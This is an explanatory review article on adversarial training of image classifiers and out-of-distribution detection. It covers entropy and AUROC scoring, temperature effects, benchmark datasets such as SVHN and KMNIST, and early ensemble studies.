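# Does adversarial training help or hurt out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers?

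## Out-of-distribution images and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. After training on a large set of labelled pictures, it tends to do well on new pictures from the same source, but it has two well-known weaknesses. First, small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture, often imperceptible to people, can make it give the wrong answer. Second, it gives one of the listed labels even to a picture of something not on the list, sometimes with high confidence. The usual remedy for the first weakness is adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures that an algorithm has altered to mislead it. Work on the second is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Researchers have published conflicting results on whether adversarial training makes OOD detection better or worse.

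### What a classifier outputs

For K classes, the last layer of the network produces K numbers called logits, z_1 to z_K, one for each class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Each p_k is positive, and together they sum to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is commonly used as its confidence. There is no option for "none of these". For example, CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, including airplanes, birds and trucks. If a CIFAR-10 classifier is given a handwritten digit, its probabilities for those ten classes must still sum to 1, so the least confident output possible is a probability of 0.1 for each class.

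Image classifiers often give high confidence to out-of-distribution images. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. They attribute such results partly to the exponential function in softmax, which turns modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. With ten classes, if nine logits are 0 and the tenth is 3, the top class gets a probability of 0.69. Raising that logit to 5 increases the probability to 0.94. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, which could help identify out-of-distribution images. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an image with low logits for every class can get the same output as one with high logits for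 every class.

A deeper reason is that training teaches a classifier only to tell its known classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-versus-dog classifier that receives an airplane. If the airplane shares some feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, the classifier may label it confidently, although it looks like neither, because training did not push the network to learn the features that would set the airplane apart. They also trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and showed it dogs. The network's internal features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats, since training had never required it to tell the two apart. They argue more generally that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label to assign, whereas OOD detection requires knowing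 whether any known label applies.

Although a classifier's confidence can be misleading by itself, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that it tends to be lower on unfamiliar images than on correctly classified familiar ones. A detector can therefore compute a score from the class probabilities, such as the top probability or the entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes), and use a threshold to decide which images to reject.

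### Near and far out-of-distribution images

In-distribution (ID) images come from the same source as the training images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, that normally means the CIFAR-10 test set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images come from another source and show none of the classes the classifier learned. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, formally defines a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the ID distribution has almost none. Because large image collections overlap, Zhang, Yang and colleagues built their CIFAR-10 test by removing 1,203 images that showed CIFAR-10 classes from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small object photographs.

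Researchers divide OOD images into near and far. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the benchmark's first version, separates them by how they differ from the training data. Near-OOD images differ only in what they show (a semantic shift), while far-OOD images also look clearly different (a covariate shift). For a CIFAR-10 classifier, near OOD means other photographs of objects, such as those in CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred different classes. Far OOD includes the handwritten digits of MNIST and, in the 2023 version, the photographed house numbers of SVHN. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same grouping.

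The line between near and far depends on the training set. The 2022 benchmark counted Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, as near for a classifier of MNIST digits, which have a similar plain background, and as far for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The line is harder to draw for ImageNet, because almost any object resembles something in its thousand varied classes. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the ImageNet test sets by how difficult they were for detectors instead of by meaning. This put iNaturalist's plant photographs in the far group, which in the 2022 version had contained only textures, MNIST and SVHN. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, kept iNaturalist as far and added a category beyond it, "extreme", for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST shown to an ImageNet classifier.

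"Far OOD" can mean a photograph of a plant in one paper and a white digit on a black background in another. A good result on digits may show only that the detector picks up a gross difference in appearance, and Yang and colleagues report this criticism of early benchmarks. Such a result is weak evidence of how well the detector handles photographs of unfamiliar objects.

### Detection and generalisation

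The abbreviation "OOD" has a second use, which causes much confusion. OOD generalisation means staying accurate on images of *known* classes whose appearance has changed, through blur, snow, a new camera or a cartoon style. OOD detection means noticing that the class is unknown. A classifier should still label a blurred dog as a dog, and the detection literature normally counts such an image as in-distribution (ID). *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several detectors, explicitly treats every image without a new class as ID, however much its appearance has shifted.

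Work on adversarial training often uses "out-of-distribution" (OOD) to refer to generalisation. *Generalist++* (2025) proposes a new form of adversarial training, and its section on performance on OOD datasets reports classification accuracy on corrupted CIFAR images. That accuracy doesn't measure whether the network would detect an image from a new class, such as a house number. Generalisation and detection may even conflict, since generalisation requires a network to ignore changes in the image, while detection requires it to respond to them. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on a task that requires both, accepting altered images of known classes while rejecting new classes, and every approach they tried had serious trouble with it.

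### How adversarial training works

Standard training looks for network parameters θ that make the average loss on the training images small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y of image x. Adversarial training puts an opponent inside this problem. In the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the aim is

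min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over labelled images, δ is a change to the pixels and S is the set of changes the opponent may make. The inner part finds the most damaging permitted change to each image. The outer part adjusts the network so that even this change does little harm.

Most papers limit δ in one of two ways. An L-infinity limit of ε lets every colour value in the image change by up to ε. An L2 limit of ε caps the square root of the summed squared changes across the whole image at ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and an L2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an L-infinity limit of 4/255 for ImageNet, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. These limits are meant to be small enough that the image's true label stays the same.

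The usual L∞ and L2 limits for CIFAR-10 allow different kinds of change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and shifting each one by 8/255, as the L∞ limit allows, produces a change with an L2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 limit. The L2 limit, however, lets an attacker move a single value by half its range. Two networks can therefore both be called "robust" but have learned to withstand rather different changes.

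No one can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so training relies on a search called projected gradient descent:

1. Start from a random point within the permitted distance of the training image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each colour value whether raising or lowering it increases the loss.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step in the harmful direction.
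4. If the result has strayed outside the permitted set, project it back to the nearest permitted point.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then update the network's parameters using the altered image and its original label.

For the L-infinity version of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues searched for perturbations in seven steps of size 2, with a limit of 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. This search finds a bad perturbation but can't guarantee that it is the worst one. They restarted it many times from different points and reached very similar losses, which is some reassurance. Older methods that take a single step and need less computation are also called adversarial training, so a result for one method may not apply to another.

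Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% on unaltered test images after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training, though the adversarially trained network still classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step attack. Later methods have improved accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images, but robust models remain less accurate than standard ones on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models from the RobustBench ranking with standard ones. Where a published standard accuracy existed for exactly the same architecture, the robust models trailed on average by 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity limit, by 4.0 under the L2 limit and by 8.5 on ImageNet. Bunzel looked up the baselines instead of retraining them, and some of the robust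 models had extra training data, so these gaps only approximate the effect of adversarial training, although their direction is hardly in doubt.

This loss of accuracy matters for OOD detection too, because images that a classifier gets wrong tend to receive low confidence, and a simple detector treats low confidence as a sign that an image is OOD. Krumpl and colleagues found that the top probability is much worse at separating OOD images from misclassified familiar images than from correctly classified ones, and a less accurate classifier misclassifies more familiar images.

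### Clean and attacked detection

An attacker can target the detector as well as the classifier. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work on both problems, distinguishes the two kinds of attack. An attack on the classifier alters a picture of a cat until the network classifies it as a dog. An attack on the detector alters a house number until the network's confidence is high enough for the detector to accept the image as in-distribution, or alters the cat until the detector rejects it. Both attacks can use projected gradient descent, but an attack on the detector follows the gradient of the OOD score instead of the classification loss.

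Clean detection is performance on unaltered images, and attacked detection is performance on images perturbed in this way. A detector can do well on one and poorly on the other. Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, measured both and reported that adversarial training made their attacks less successful but generally worsened clean detection. A paper that reports only attacked detection could present the same network as an improvement. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't guarantee better attacked detection either, because it perturbs only in-distribution images, and only to raise the classification loss.

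### Two opposed expectations

The argument that adversarial training could help out-of-distribution detection goes back at least to Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016). *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* interpreted one-step adversarial training as a computationally efficient way to smooth a network's predictions. It raises the probability of the right label throughout a small neighbourhood of each training image, using a direction in which the loss is high because a random direction might make no difference. If outputs change more gradually from one image to the next, a faint accidental pattern in an out-of-distribution image should be less able to push the network to near-certainty. Croce and colleagues found that robust networks are smoother than standard ones of the same architecture.

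This argument is weakest for images far from the training data. The training objective constrains the network only in small neighbourhoods around the training images, and a photograph of a house number lies far outside all of them. Within those neighbourhoods, the objective rewards higher confidence in the correct label, and it does not reward low confidence anywhere. Any reduction in confidence on remote images would be a side effect of smoothness, which may or may not extend that far.

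Adversarial training may hurt out-of-distribution detection because a network that must withstand small perturbations has to rely less on the fine patterns they can change. Some of those patterns may be what distinguishes unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Song and colleagues explained their results this way. They plotted the internal features of a standard and a robust CIFAR-10 network in two dimensions. Familiar images were clearly separated from unfamiliar ones in the standard network but overlapped considerably with them in the robust one. This fits the explanation but is only suggestive, because such plots can distort distances.

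Adversarial training may also lower a classifier's confidence on in-distribution images. Croce and colleagues found that most L-infinity robust models on CIFAR-10 are markedly underconfident, meaning that their predictions are right more often than their stated probabilities imply. Krumpl and colleagues likewise report that adversarial training compresses the margins between logits. If confidence drops on in-distribution images, low confidence becomes a less reliable sign that an image is out of distribution.

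Both expectations can be correct about the same network, because they concern different quantities. Suppose adversarial training lowered the network's confidence on every image, familiar or strange, without changing how the images rank by confidence. The network would be less overconfident on strange images, as the optimists predict. But a detector that compares confidence with a threshold would not improve, because any old threshold could be replaced by a new one that accepts and rejects exactly the same images.

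## Predictive entropy as a score and AUROC as its measure

To find out whether adversarial training changes OOD detection, researchers need a score for how unfamiliar an image is to the classifier and a measure of how well that score separates OOD images from ID ones. They often use predictive entropy as the score and AUROC as the measure. Entropy and AUROC can move in opposite directions, so a rise in entropy doesn't necessarily mean a rise in AUROC.

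### The entropy of a classifier's output

For an image x with class probabilities p_1 to p_K, predictive entropy is

H(x) = −[p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + … + p_K log p_K]

where a class with zero probability contributes nothing. The entropy is 0 when a single class has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, log K, when every class has probability 1/K. With natural logarithms, which *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) specifies in its OOD tests, the maximum for ten classes is ln 10, or about 2.30. With base-2 logarithms the same output would have an entropy of 3.32, so entropies from two papers are comparable only if the base and the number of classes match.

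If a ten-class network gives one class a probability of 0.991 and each of the other nine 0.001, the entropy is about 0.07. The large probability contributes 0.009 of this and the nine small ones together contribute 0.062. If the network instead gives one class 0.37 and each of the others 0.07, the entropy is 2.04, close to the maximum. *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026) still uses entropy as a baseline for OOD detection, treating a high value as the sign of an unfamiliar image.

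The main alternative to entropy is the top probability, or maximum softmax probability (MSP), which ignores how the remaining probability is divided. If a network gives two classes 0.5 each, the MSP is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. If it gives one class 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly over nine others, the MSP is still 0.5, but the entropy is 1.79. The two scores can also rank images in opposite orders. An output with 0.55 on one class and 0.05 on each of nine others has a higher MSP than the even two-class split, so it looks more in-distribution by that score. But its entropy is 1.68, so it looks much more out-of-distribution by entropy.

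*Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses* (2022) prefers entropy because it uses every output of the network instead of one. That is reasonable, but the practical difference from MSP may be small. Hendrycks and Gimpel also scored images by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the output from a uniform distribution, which in its usual direction equals log K minus the entropy and so ranks images exactly as entropy does. The AUROC values for this score were highly correlated with those for MSP. But their networks had standard training, and a robust network may distribute probability differently among the classes below its top prediction.

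A single paper may also use both predictive entropy and the top softmax probability. In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019) plotted histograms of predictive entropy for CIFAR-10 networks and printed AUROC values beside them, but computed those values from the top softmax probability, so they do not exactly summarize the histograms.

### Building AUROC from pairs of images

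AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the fraction of all possible pairs of one ID image and one OOD image in which the OOD image has the higher entropy, with a tie counting as half.

Suppose network A produces entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 on four ID images and 0.3, 0.8 and 1.2 on three OOD images. The OOD image at 0.3 has a higher entropy than two of the ID images, the one at 0.8 exceeds three, and the one at 1.2 exceeds all four. Nine of the twelve ID-OOD pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75.

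The area under the ROC curve gives the same value. The curve plots the share of OOD images rejected (vertical axis) against the share of ID images rejected (horizontal axis) as the threshold falls from a level at which the detector rejects nothing. For network A, the curve has a height of 1/3 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis, 2/3 over the second quarter and 1 over the remaining half, so the area is 1/12 + 2/12 + 6/12, which is again 0.75.

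A random score has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggest a scale on which 0.9 or more is excellent and 0.7 to 0.8 is fair, though they call it debatable and imprecise.

### Higher entropy without better detection

Network B is less confident. Its entropies are 0.6, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.7 on the same four ID images, and 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5 on the three OOD images. The OOD image at 0.9 has higher entropy than one ID image, the one at 1.1 has higher entropy than two, and the one at 1.5 has higher entropy than three, so only six of the twelve pairs are in the right order.

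| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy, ID images | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| Mean entropy, OOD images | 0.77 | 1.17 |
| Pairs in the right order | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Network B is less confident on OOD images, but its entropy on ID images has risen even more, and it detects OOD images no better than chance. Many robust networks are also underconfident on ID images, so OOD entropy alone is not enough to show that adversarial training improved detection.

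Conversely, a network can be very confident about everything and still have a perfect AUROC, as when its ID entropies range from 0.01 to 0.04 and its OOD entropies from 0.1 to 0.3. Reporting the gap between the two mean entropies is not enough either. If the entropy of network A's most uncertain OOD image rose from 1.2 to 2.2, the mean OOD entropy would rise to 1.10, but no ID-OOD pair would change order, so AUROC would stay the same.

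Hendrycks and Gimpel's results include a real case of this, with MSP as the score. On photographs of scenes, their CIFAR-10 network had an average top probability of 72%, and their CIFAR-100 network had only 56%. The CIFAR-100 network was less confident on these images, yet its AUROC was lower, at 0.91 against 0.95. On random noise, both networks had an average top probability of 77%, but the AUROC was 0.88 for the CIFAR-100 network and 0.97 for the CIFAR-10 network. The CIFAR-100 network probably had lower AUROCs because it was also less sure of familiar images. It misclassified about 21% of its own test images, against 5% for the CIFAR-10 network. The comparison isn't clean, because the networks had different numbers of classes, but it shows that average confidence on OOD images is a poor guide to AUROC.

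Osawa and colleagues found something similar in their entropy histograms for MC-dropout, which averages a network's outputs while randomly switching off some of its units. On one CIFAR-10 network, MC-dropout gave high entropy on OOD images, which would have looked like a success on its own. But it also gave high entropy on the CIFAR-10 test images, which Osawa and colleagues interpreted as a sign of too much noise.

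### Changing the score without changing the ranking

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation of the score, such as squaring the entropy, dividing it by ln K or switching to base-2 logarithms, leaves it unchanged. This makes AUROC a good way to compare networks whose typical entropies differ.

AUROC can, however, depend on how confident a network is. The simplest way to change a network's confidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a positive number T before applying softmax. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularised it as a way to make a classifier's probabilities match its accuracy. Practitioners usually choose the T that minimises the classification loss on held-out labelled images, which is above 1 for an overconfident network and below 1 for an underconfident one.

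Changing the temperature T doesn't change the predicted class, because dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in order. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising T raises the entropy of any output, and *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) proves that the increase is strict unless all the logits are equal. These results concern one image at a time, so they don't imply that two images stay in the same order when ranked by entropy. The entropy of one may rise faster than that of the other.

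Suppose a network has three classes (cat, dog and truck). A familiar photograph of a cat has logits of 2, 2 and −10, so the network splits the probability evenly between cat and dog and gives truck almost none. A house number has logits of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. At T = 1 the house number has the higher entropy, 0.83 against 0.69, and the detector ranks the pair correctly. At T = 0.5 the cat's entropy is still 0.69 but the house number's drops to 0.37, which reverses the ranking even though the network's parameters and logits have not changed.

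The reversal happens because entropy depends on different properties of the logits at different temperatures. At a low temperature, nearly all the probability goes to the class with the largest logit and any classes with logits close to it, so entropy depends mainly on the gap between the top two logits. That gap is 0 for the cat and 1.5 for the house number, so the cat has the higher entropy. At a high temperature, entropy is approximately ln K − V/(2T²), where V is the variance of the logits across the classes, so a larger variance means lower entropy. The variance is 32 for the cat and 0.5 for the house number, so the house number has the higher entropy.

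MSP has the same problem, but neither score has it with only two classes, because both then depend only on the gap between the two logits. With three or more classes, temperature scaling does not always preserve the ranking of images by confidence, although *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) states that it does. In a three-class example from *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), one image has a higher MSP than another at T = 1 (0.576 against 0.512) but a lower one at T = 3 (0.411 against 0.428). In a four-class example from *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), the ranking of three images changes both when T falls to 0.3 and when it rises to 3.

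It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* predicts that temperature will reorder very few images. But in *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), rescaling the networks' outputs with a temperature of about 15 lowered the AUROC of their softmax confidence from 0.841 to 0.789, averaged over ten training runs. The task was to tell right answers from wrong ones, not ID from OOD, and 15 is a large temperature, so this is evidence that the effect can be substantial but not an estimate of its usual size.

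Adversarial training can therefore move AUROC in either direction by softening the network's outputs in general, even if the network has learned nothing new about out-of-distribution images. Calibrating both networks before comparing them doesn't remove this effect. An overconfident standard network would need a higher temperature and an underconfident robust one a lower temperature, and each adjustment could change how some images rank by entropy. A careful study would report AUROC at several temperatures.

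### FPR95 and AUPR

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working detector has to use one. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. Setting this threshold requires only ID images, which is convenient because the operator of a real system rarely knows what OOD images will turn up.

Network A has only four ID images, so the detector can't accept exactly 95% of them. Suppose it must accept all four. The threshold is then 0.9, and the detector wrongly accepts two of the three OOD images. For network B, the threshold is 1.7, and the detector wrongly accepts all three OOD images.

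Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that some papers define FPR95 the other way round. In this version, FPR95 is the share of ID images rejected by mistake at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images. For network A, catching all three OOD images means rejecting everything with an entropy of 0.3 or more, which includes two of the four ID images. FPR95 is then 0.50 instead of 0.67 for the same scores. AUROC has no such ambiguity, because swapping the roles of the two groups doesn't change the fraction of correctly ordered pairs.

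FPR95 and AUROC can also rank the difficulty of two tasks differently. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested a CIFAR-100 network with MSP. Its AUROC was 0.84 on Gaussian noise and 0.80 on cropped photographs of scenes, so the noise seems easier to detect. But at the 95% threshold, the detector accepted 99.2% of the noise images and only 74.0% of the scenes. The noise images apparently scored below most familiar images but above the least confident 5%, where the threshold lies.

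AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, is a third measure. With OOD images as the positive class, recall is the share of OOD images that the detector rejects, and precision is the share of rejected images that are OOD. AUPR summarises precision across all levels of recall. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how common OOD images are in the test set. Suppose a detector rejects 80% of OOD images and 10% of ID images. If the two groups are equally large, its precision is 89%. If only one image in a hundred is OOD, the same detector's precision is about 7%.

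An AUPR value is hard to interpret without the size of each test set. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images and the SVHN test set has 26,032, so a random score has an AUPR of about 0.72 when the task is to detect the SVHN images. Osawa and colleagues didn't report AUPR, but they used all 73,257 SVHN training images as their OOD set, which would raise the random value to 0.88. Hendrycks and Gimpel print the random value next to each result. According to *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), researchers usually balance the two groups one to one. That makes results comparable, but a detector with a high AUROC on a balanced test can still raise mostly false alarms where OOD images are rare.

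### What AUROC hides

A high AUROC means that good thresholds may exist, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find them in advance. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund tested ODIN, a detector that combines MSP with temperature scaling and a small change to the input, on a CIFAR-10 network. Its AUROC on SVHN was 0.899, but with a threshold that rejected 5% of CIFAR-10 images, it missed 50.9% of SVHN images. The same threshold missed only 4.3% of images from Tiny ImageNet, where the AUROC was 0.991. Setting the threshold with CIFAR-100 images instead reduced the share of SVHN images missed to 17.0% but raised the share of CIFAR-10 images rejected to 19.6%.

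Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a different measure, the area under the threshold curve, which averages the two error rates over all thresholds between 0 and 1. It improves as the gap between ID and OOD scores widens, which AUROC does not measure. However, they acknowledge that it changes when the scores are rescaled. This is a serious drawback when comparing standard and robust networks, since a general loss of confidence would alter the result even if the ranking stayed the same.

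An AUROC below 0.5 means that the ranking is backwards, with OOD images tending to have lower entropy than ID ones. If network B had entropies of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on its three OOD images, only one pair in twelve would be in the right order, an AUROC of 0.08. A detector that rejected low-entropy images instead would have an AUROC of 0.92, but its designer would have to know beforehand that OOD images would get low entropy, and the next OOD set might get high entropy. An average over several OOD sets can hide a backwards ranking. AUROCs of 0.9 on one set and 0.3 on another average to 0.6, which looks like a weak detector rather than one that fails badly on particular images.

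AUROC can be exactly 0.5 even when the ID and OOD scores are not mixed together. For example, if the ID entropies are 0.1, 0.2, 1.5 and 1.6 and the OOD entropies are 0.8 and 0.9, the AUROC is 0.5, but a detector that rejected only the middle range would make no mistakes. Plots of the full entropy distributions reveal such cases, so they would be a useful addition to any table of AUROC values.

Finally, AUROC depends on which ID images are included. Most tests use the whole ID test set, including images the network misclassifies. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, argue that a detector ought to reject those images, so a test shouldn't penalise it for doing so. On an ImageNet network, they compared MSP with GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients. MSP's FPR95 was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's with all ID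 images included, but 16.55% better with only the correctly classified ones. Robust networks misclassify more ID images than standard ones, so this choice could change which of the two scores better. Including all ID images shows how the complete system behaves, while including only the correctly classified ones comes closer to isolating the network's response to OOD images. Even then, the two networks would be tested on different ID images unless the experimenter kept only those that both classify correctly.

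### The SVHN and KMNIST images

SVHN (Street View House Numbers) is a dataset of digits from photographs of house fronts. For *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Netzer, Wang and colleagues collected the photographs from Google Street View in various countries, used a detector to find the numbers and paid online workers to transcribe them. The name SVHN covers two versions of the data. The usual one contains single digits in colour, resized to 32 by 32 pixels, with 73,257 for training, 26,032 for testing and another 531,131 "extra" digits that are somewhat easier to read. The other contains whole house numbers, with 33,402 training and 13,068 test images according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers*.

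SVHN digits vary widely in font, lighting and sharpness. Their height in the original photographs ranged from 9 to 403 pixels, with a median of 28, so resizing enlarged some and shrank others. Netzer and colleagues estimated that people read 98.0% of the test digits correctly. SVHN is a convenient OOD set for a CIFAR-10 classifier because its images have the same size and number of colour channels as CIFAR-10 images, and none of the ten digits is a CIFAR-10 class. It isn't OOD for a classifier of MNIST digits, because it shows the same ten classes in a new style.

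KMNIST, or Kuzushiji-MNIST, contains images of Japanese characters in a cursive script that most Japanese readers today cannot read. In *Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature*, Clanuwat, Bober-Irizar and colleagues (2018) took the characters from scans of 35 books printed in the 18th century. The dataset has ten classes, each a hiragana character, with 6,000 training and 1,000 test images per class, all greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels. Some classes include several quite different shapes because people once wrote the same syllable in more than one way, which makes KMNIST harder to classify than MNIST. The same type of network reached 97.8% accuracy on KMNIST and 99.6% on MNIST.

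Clanuwat and colleagues designed KMNIST as a drop-in replacement for MNIST, with the same image size, file format and number of images. An MNIST classifier can therefore take KMNIST images without conversion, and the two datasets differ mostly in the shape of the strokes. This makes KMNIST a fairer test of a digit classifier than photographs or noise. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, however, both KMNIST and MNIST are far OOD.

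### Preparing the images

A network accepts images of one size and with one number of channels, so experimenters often have to convert the OOD images. TensorFlow supplies KMNIST as 28 by 28 pixel images with one channel, while a CIFAR-10 network takes 32 by 32 pixel images with three. Experimenters usually copy the grey values into all three channels. To match the size, they can add a border two pixels wide, which keeps the strokes sharp, or stretch the image, which blurs them slightly. Robust and standard networks may respond differently to sharp edges and fine detail, so the conversion could affect one more than the other.

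Liang and colleagues show how large the effect of such choices can be. They fitted Tiny ImageNet photographs to their networks either by cropping a 32 by 32 pixel patch or by shrinking the whole photograph to that size. With MSP, a CIFAR-100 network had an AUROC of 0.830 on the patches and 0.704 on the shrunken photographs. They suggest that shrunken photographs resemble CIFAR images more closely because they keep the overall layout, while a patch shows only local detail. For a CIFAR-10 network of the same type, the difference was much smaller (0.953 against 0.941), so a choice that has little effect on one network can still matter for another.

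Normalisation is another source of variation. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) scales all pixel values to between 0 and 1. Many experimenters also subtract the mean of the training images and divide by their standard deviation. OOD images should go through the same steps, using the training set's mean and standard deviation. Suppose the training photographs have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. A black pixel in an OOD image then becomes −2. If an experimenter instead normalised images of grey characters on black with their own mean of 0.2 and standard deviation of 0.35, a black pixel would become −0.57. The network would then receive the black background as mid-grey.

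Normalisation also affects the perturbation size. Epsilon normally refers to pixel values between 0 and 1. If someone applied a limit of 8/255 to values already divided by a standard deviation of 0.25, the real limit would be only 2/255 on the original pixel scale, and the network would have trained against a much weaker attack than intended.

Papers can also use different versions of the same dataset. The maintainers of KMNIST fixed minor image-processing bugs on 5 February 2019 and found slightly better performance with the corrected images, according to the project's notes as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. Such a difference is unlikely to reverse a result, but it could explain a small disagreement between papers.

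The number of images determines how precise an AUROC value is. A common approximation puts the standard error of an AUROC of 0.9 at about 0.02 with 100 images in each group and about 0.002 with 10,000. Sampling error is therefore a minor concern with the full test sets.

Two networks trained by the same recipe but with different random seeds can score the same image differently, because the seed sets the starting parameters and the order of the training images. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection From Semantic Similarity Scores* (2020) found that its scores shifted markedly between runs and recommends a vote among five networks. Those were not entropy scores, and Osawa and colleagues, who averaged their OOD results over three runs, describe the standard deviations as small. Still, larger test sets cannot reduce this variation. If one standard and one robust network have AUROC values of 0.90 and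 0.88, the difference may come from the seeds, and only repeated training can rule that out.

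## Ensembles and Bayesian networks: early evidence that robust training helps

Two early studies suggest that adversarial training improves a classifier's uncertainty on unfamiliar images. The first averaged the outputs of several networks, and the second used Bayesian networks, which average over many sets of weights. Both found higher entropy on OOD images after robust training, but neither reported AUROC. In the first study, averaging seems to have mattered much more than adversarial training.

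### Adversarial training in deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same architecture, each trained from a different random start. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended using five, averaging their class probabilities and taking the entropy of the average. Adversarial training was an optional part of the recipe. For each training image x, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and took a single step:

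x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient)

The method uses only the sign of the gradient, so each pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε. Training then minimised the sum of the losses on x and x′, with the same label for both. Unaltered and altered images therefore had equal weight, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained on altered images alone.

The step was only 1% of each pixel's range in the training data, or about 2.55 on a scale of 0 to 255. Taken literally, this rule leaves a pixel unchanged if it is black in every training digit, as MNIST's corner pixels are. An unfamiliar image may well have corner pixels that aren't black.

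Adversarial training was meant to smooth the network's predictions, ideally along every combination of upward and downward pixel changes. A 784-pixel MNIST image has 2^784 such combinations, so Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used only the one given by the gradient. To check whether the direction mattered, they also trained networks on images altered in random directions. On MNIST, adversarial directions gave better accuracy, a lower classification loss on test images and a lower Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities) than random ones. Adversarial training therefore did more than add noise, but all three measures were computed on in-distribution digits.

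The benefit was less clear elsewhere. On SVHN, adversarial training helped a single network slightly, and the effect shrank as the ensemble grew. On ten regression datasets, where the network predicts a number instead of a class, adversarial training made no significant difference.

### Entropy histograms for letters and photographs

For their main OOD test, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave their MNIST networks images from NotMNIST, a set of letters in the same format as the digits. They plotted histograms of predictive entropy for ensembles of different sizes. As the ensemble grew, entropy stayed low on the digits and rose on the letters. The peak of the letter histogram moved toward higher entropy slightly faster with adversarial training than without it, so they concluded that adversarial training helps with unseen classes.

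That is weak evidence for better detection, since the peak can rise without any change in AUROC. The researchers also trained networks on SVHN and tested them on CIFAR-10, the reverse of the usual pairing. The ensembles were less confident on the CIFAR-10 images than MC-dropout was, but the researchers reported no separate benefit from adversarial training. In a third test, they trained on ImageNet's dogs and treated its other classes as unfamiliar. They lacked the computing power to try adversarial training there.

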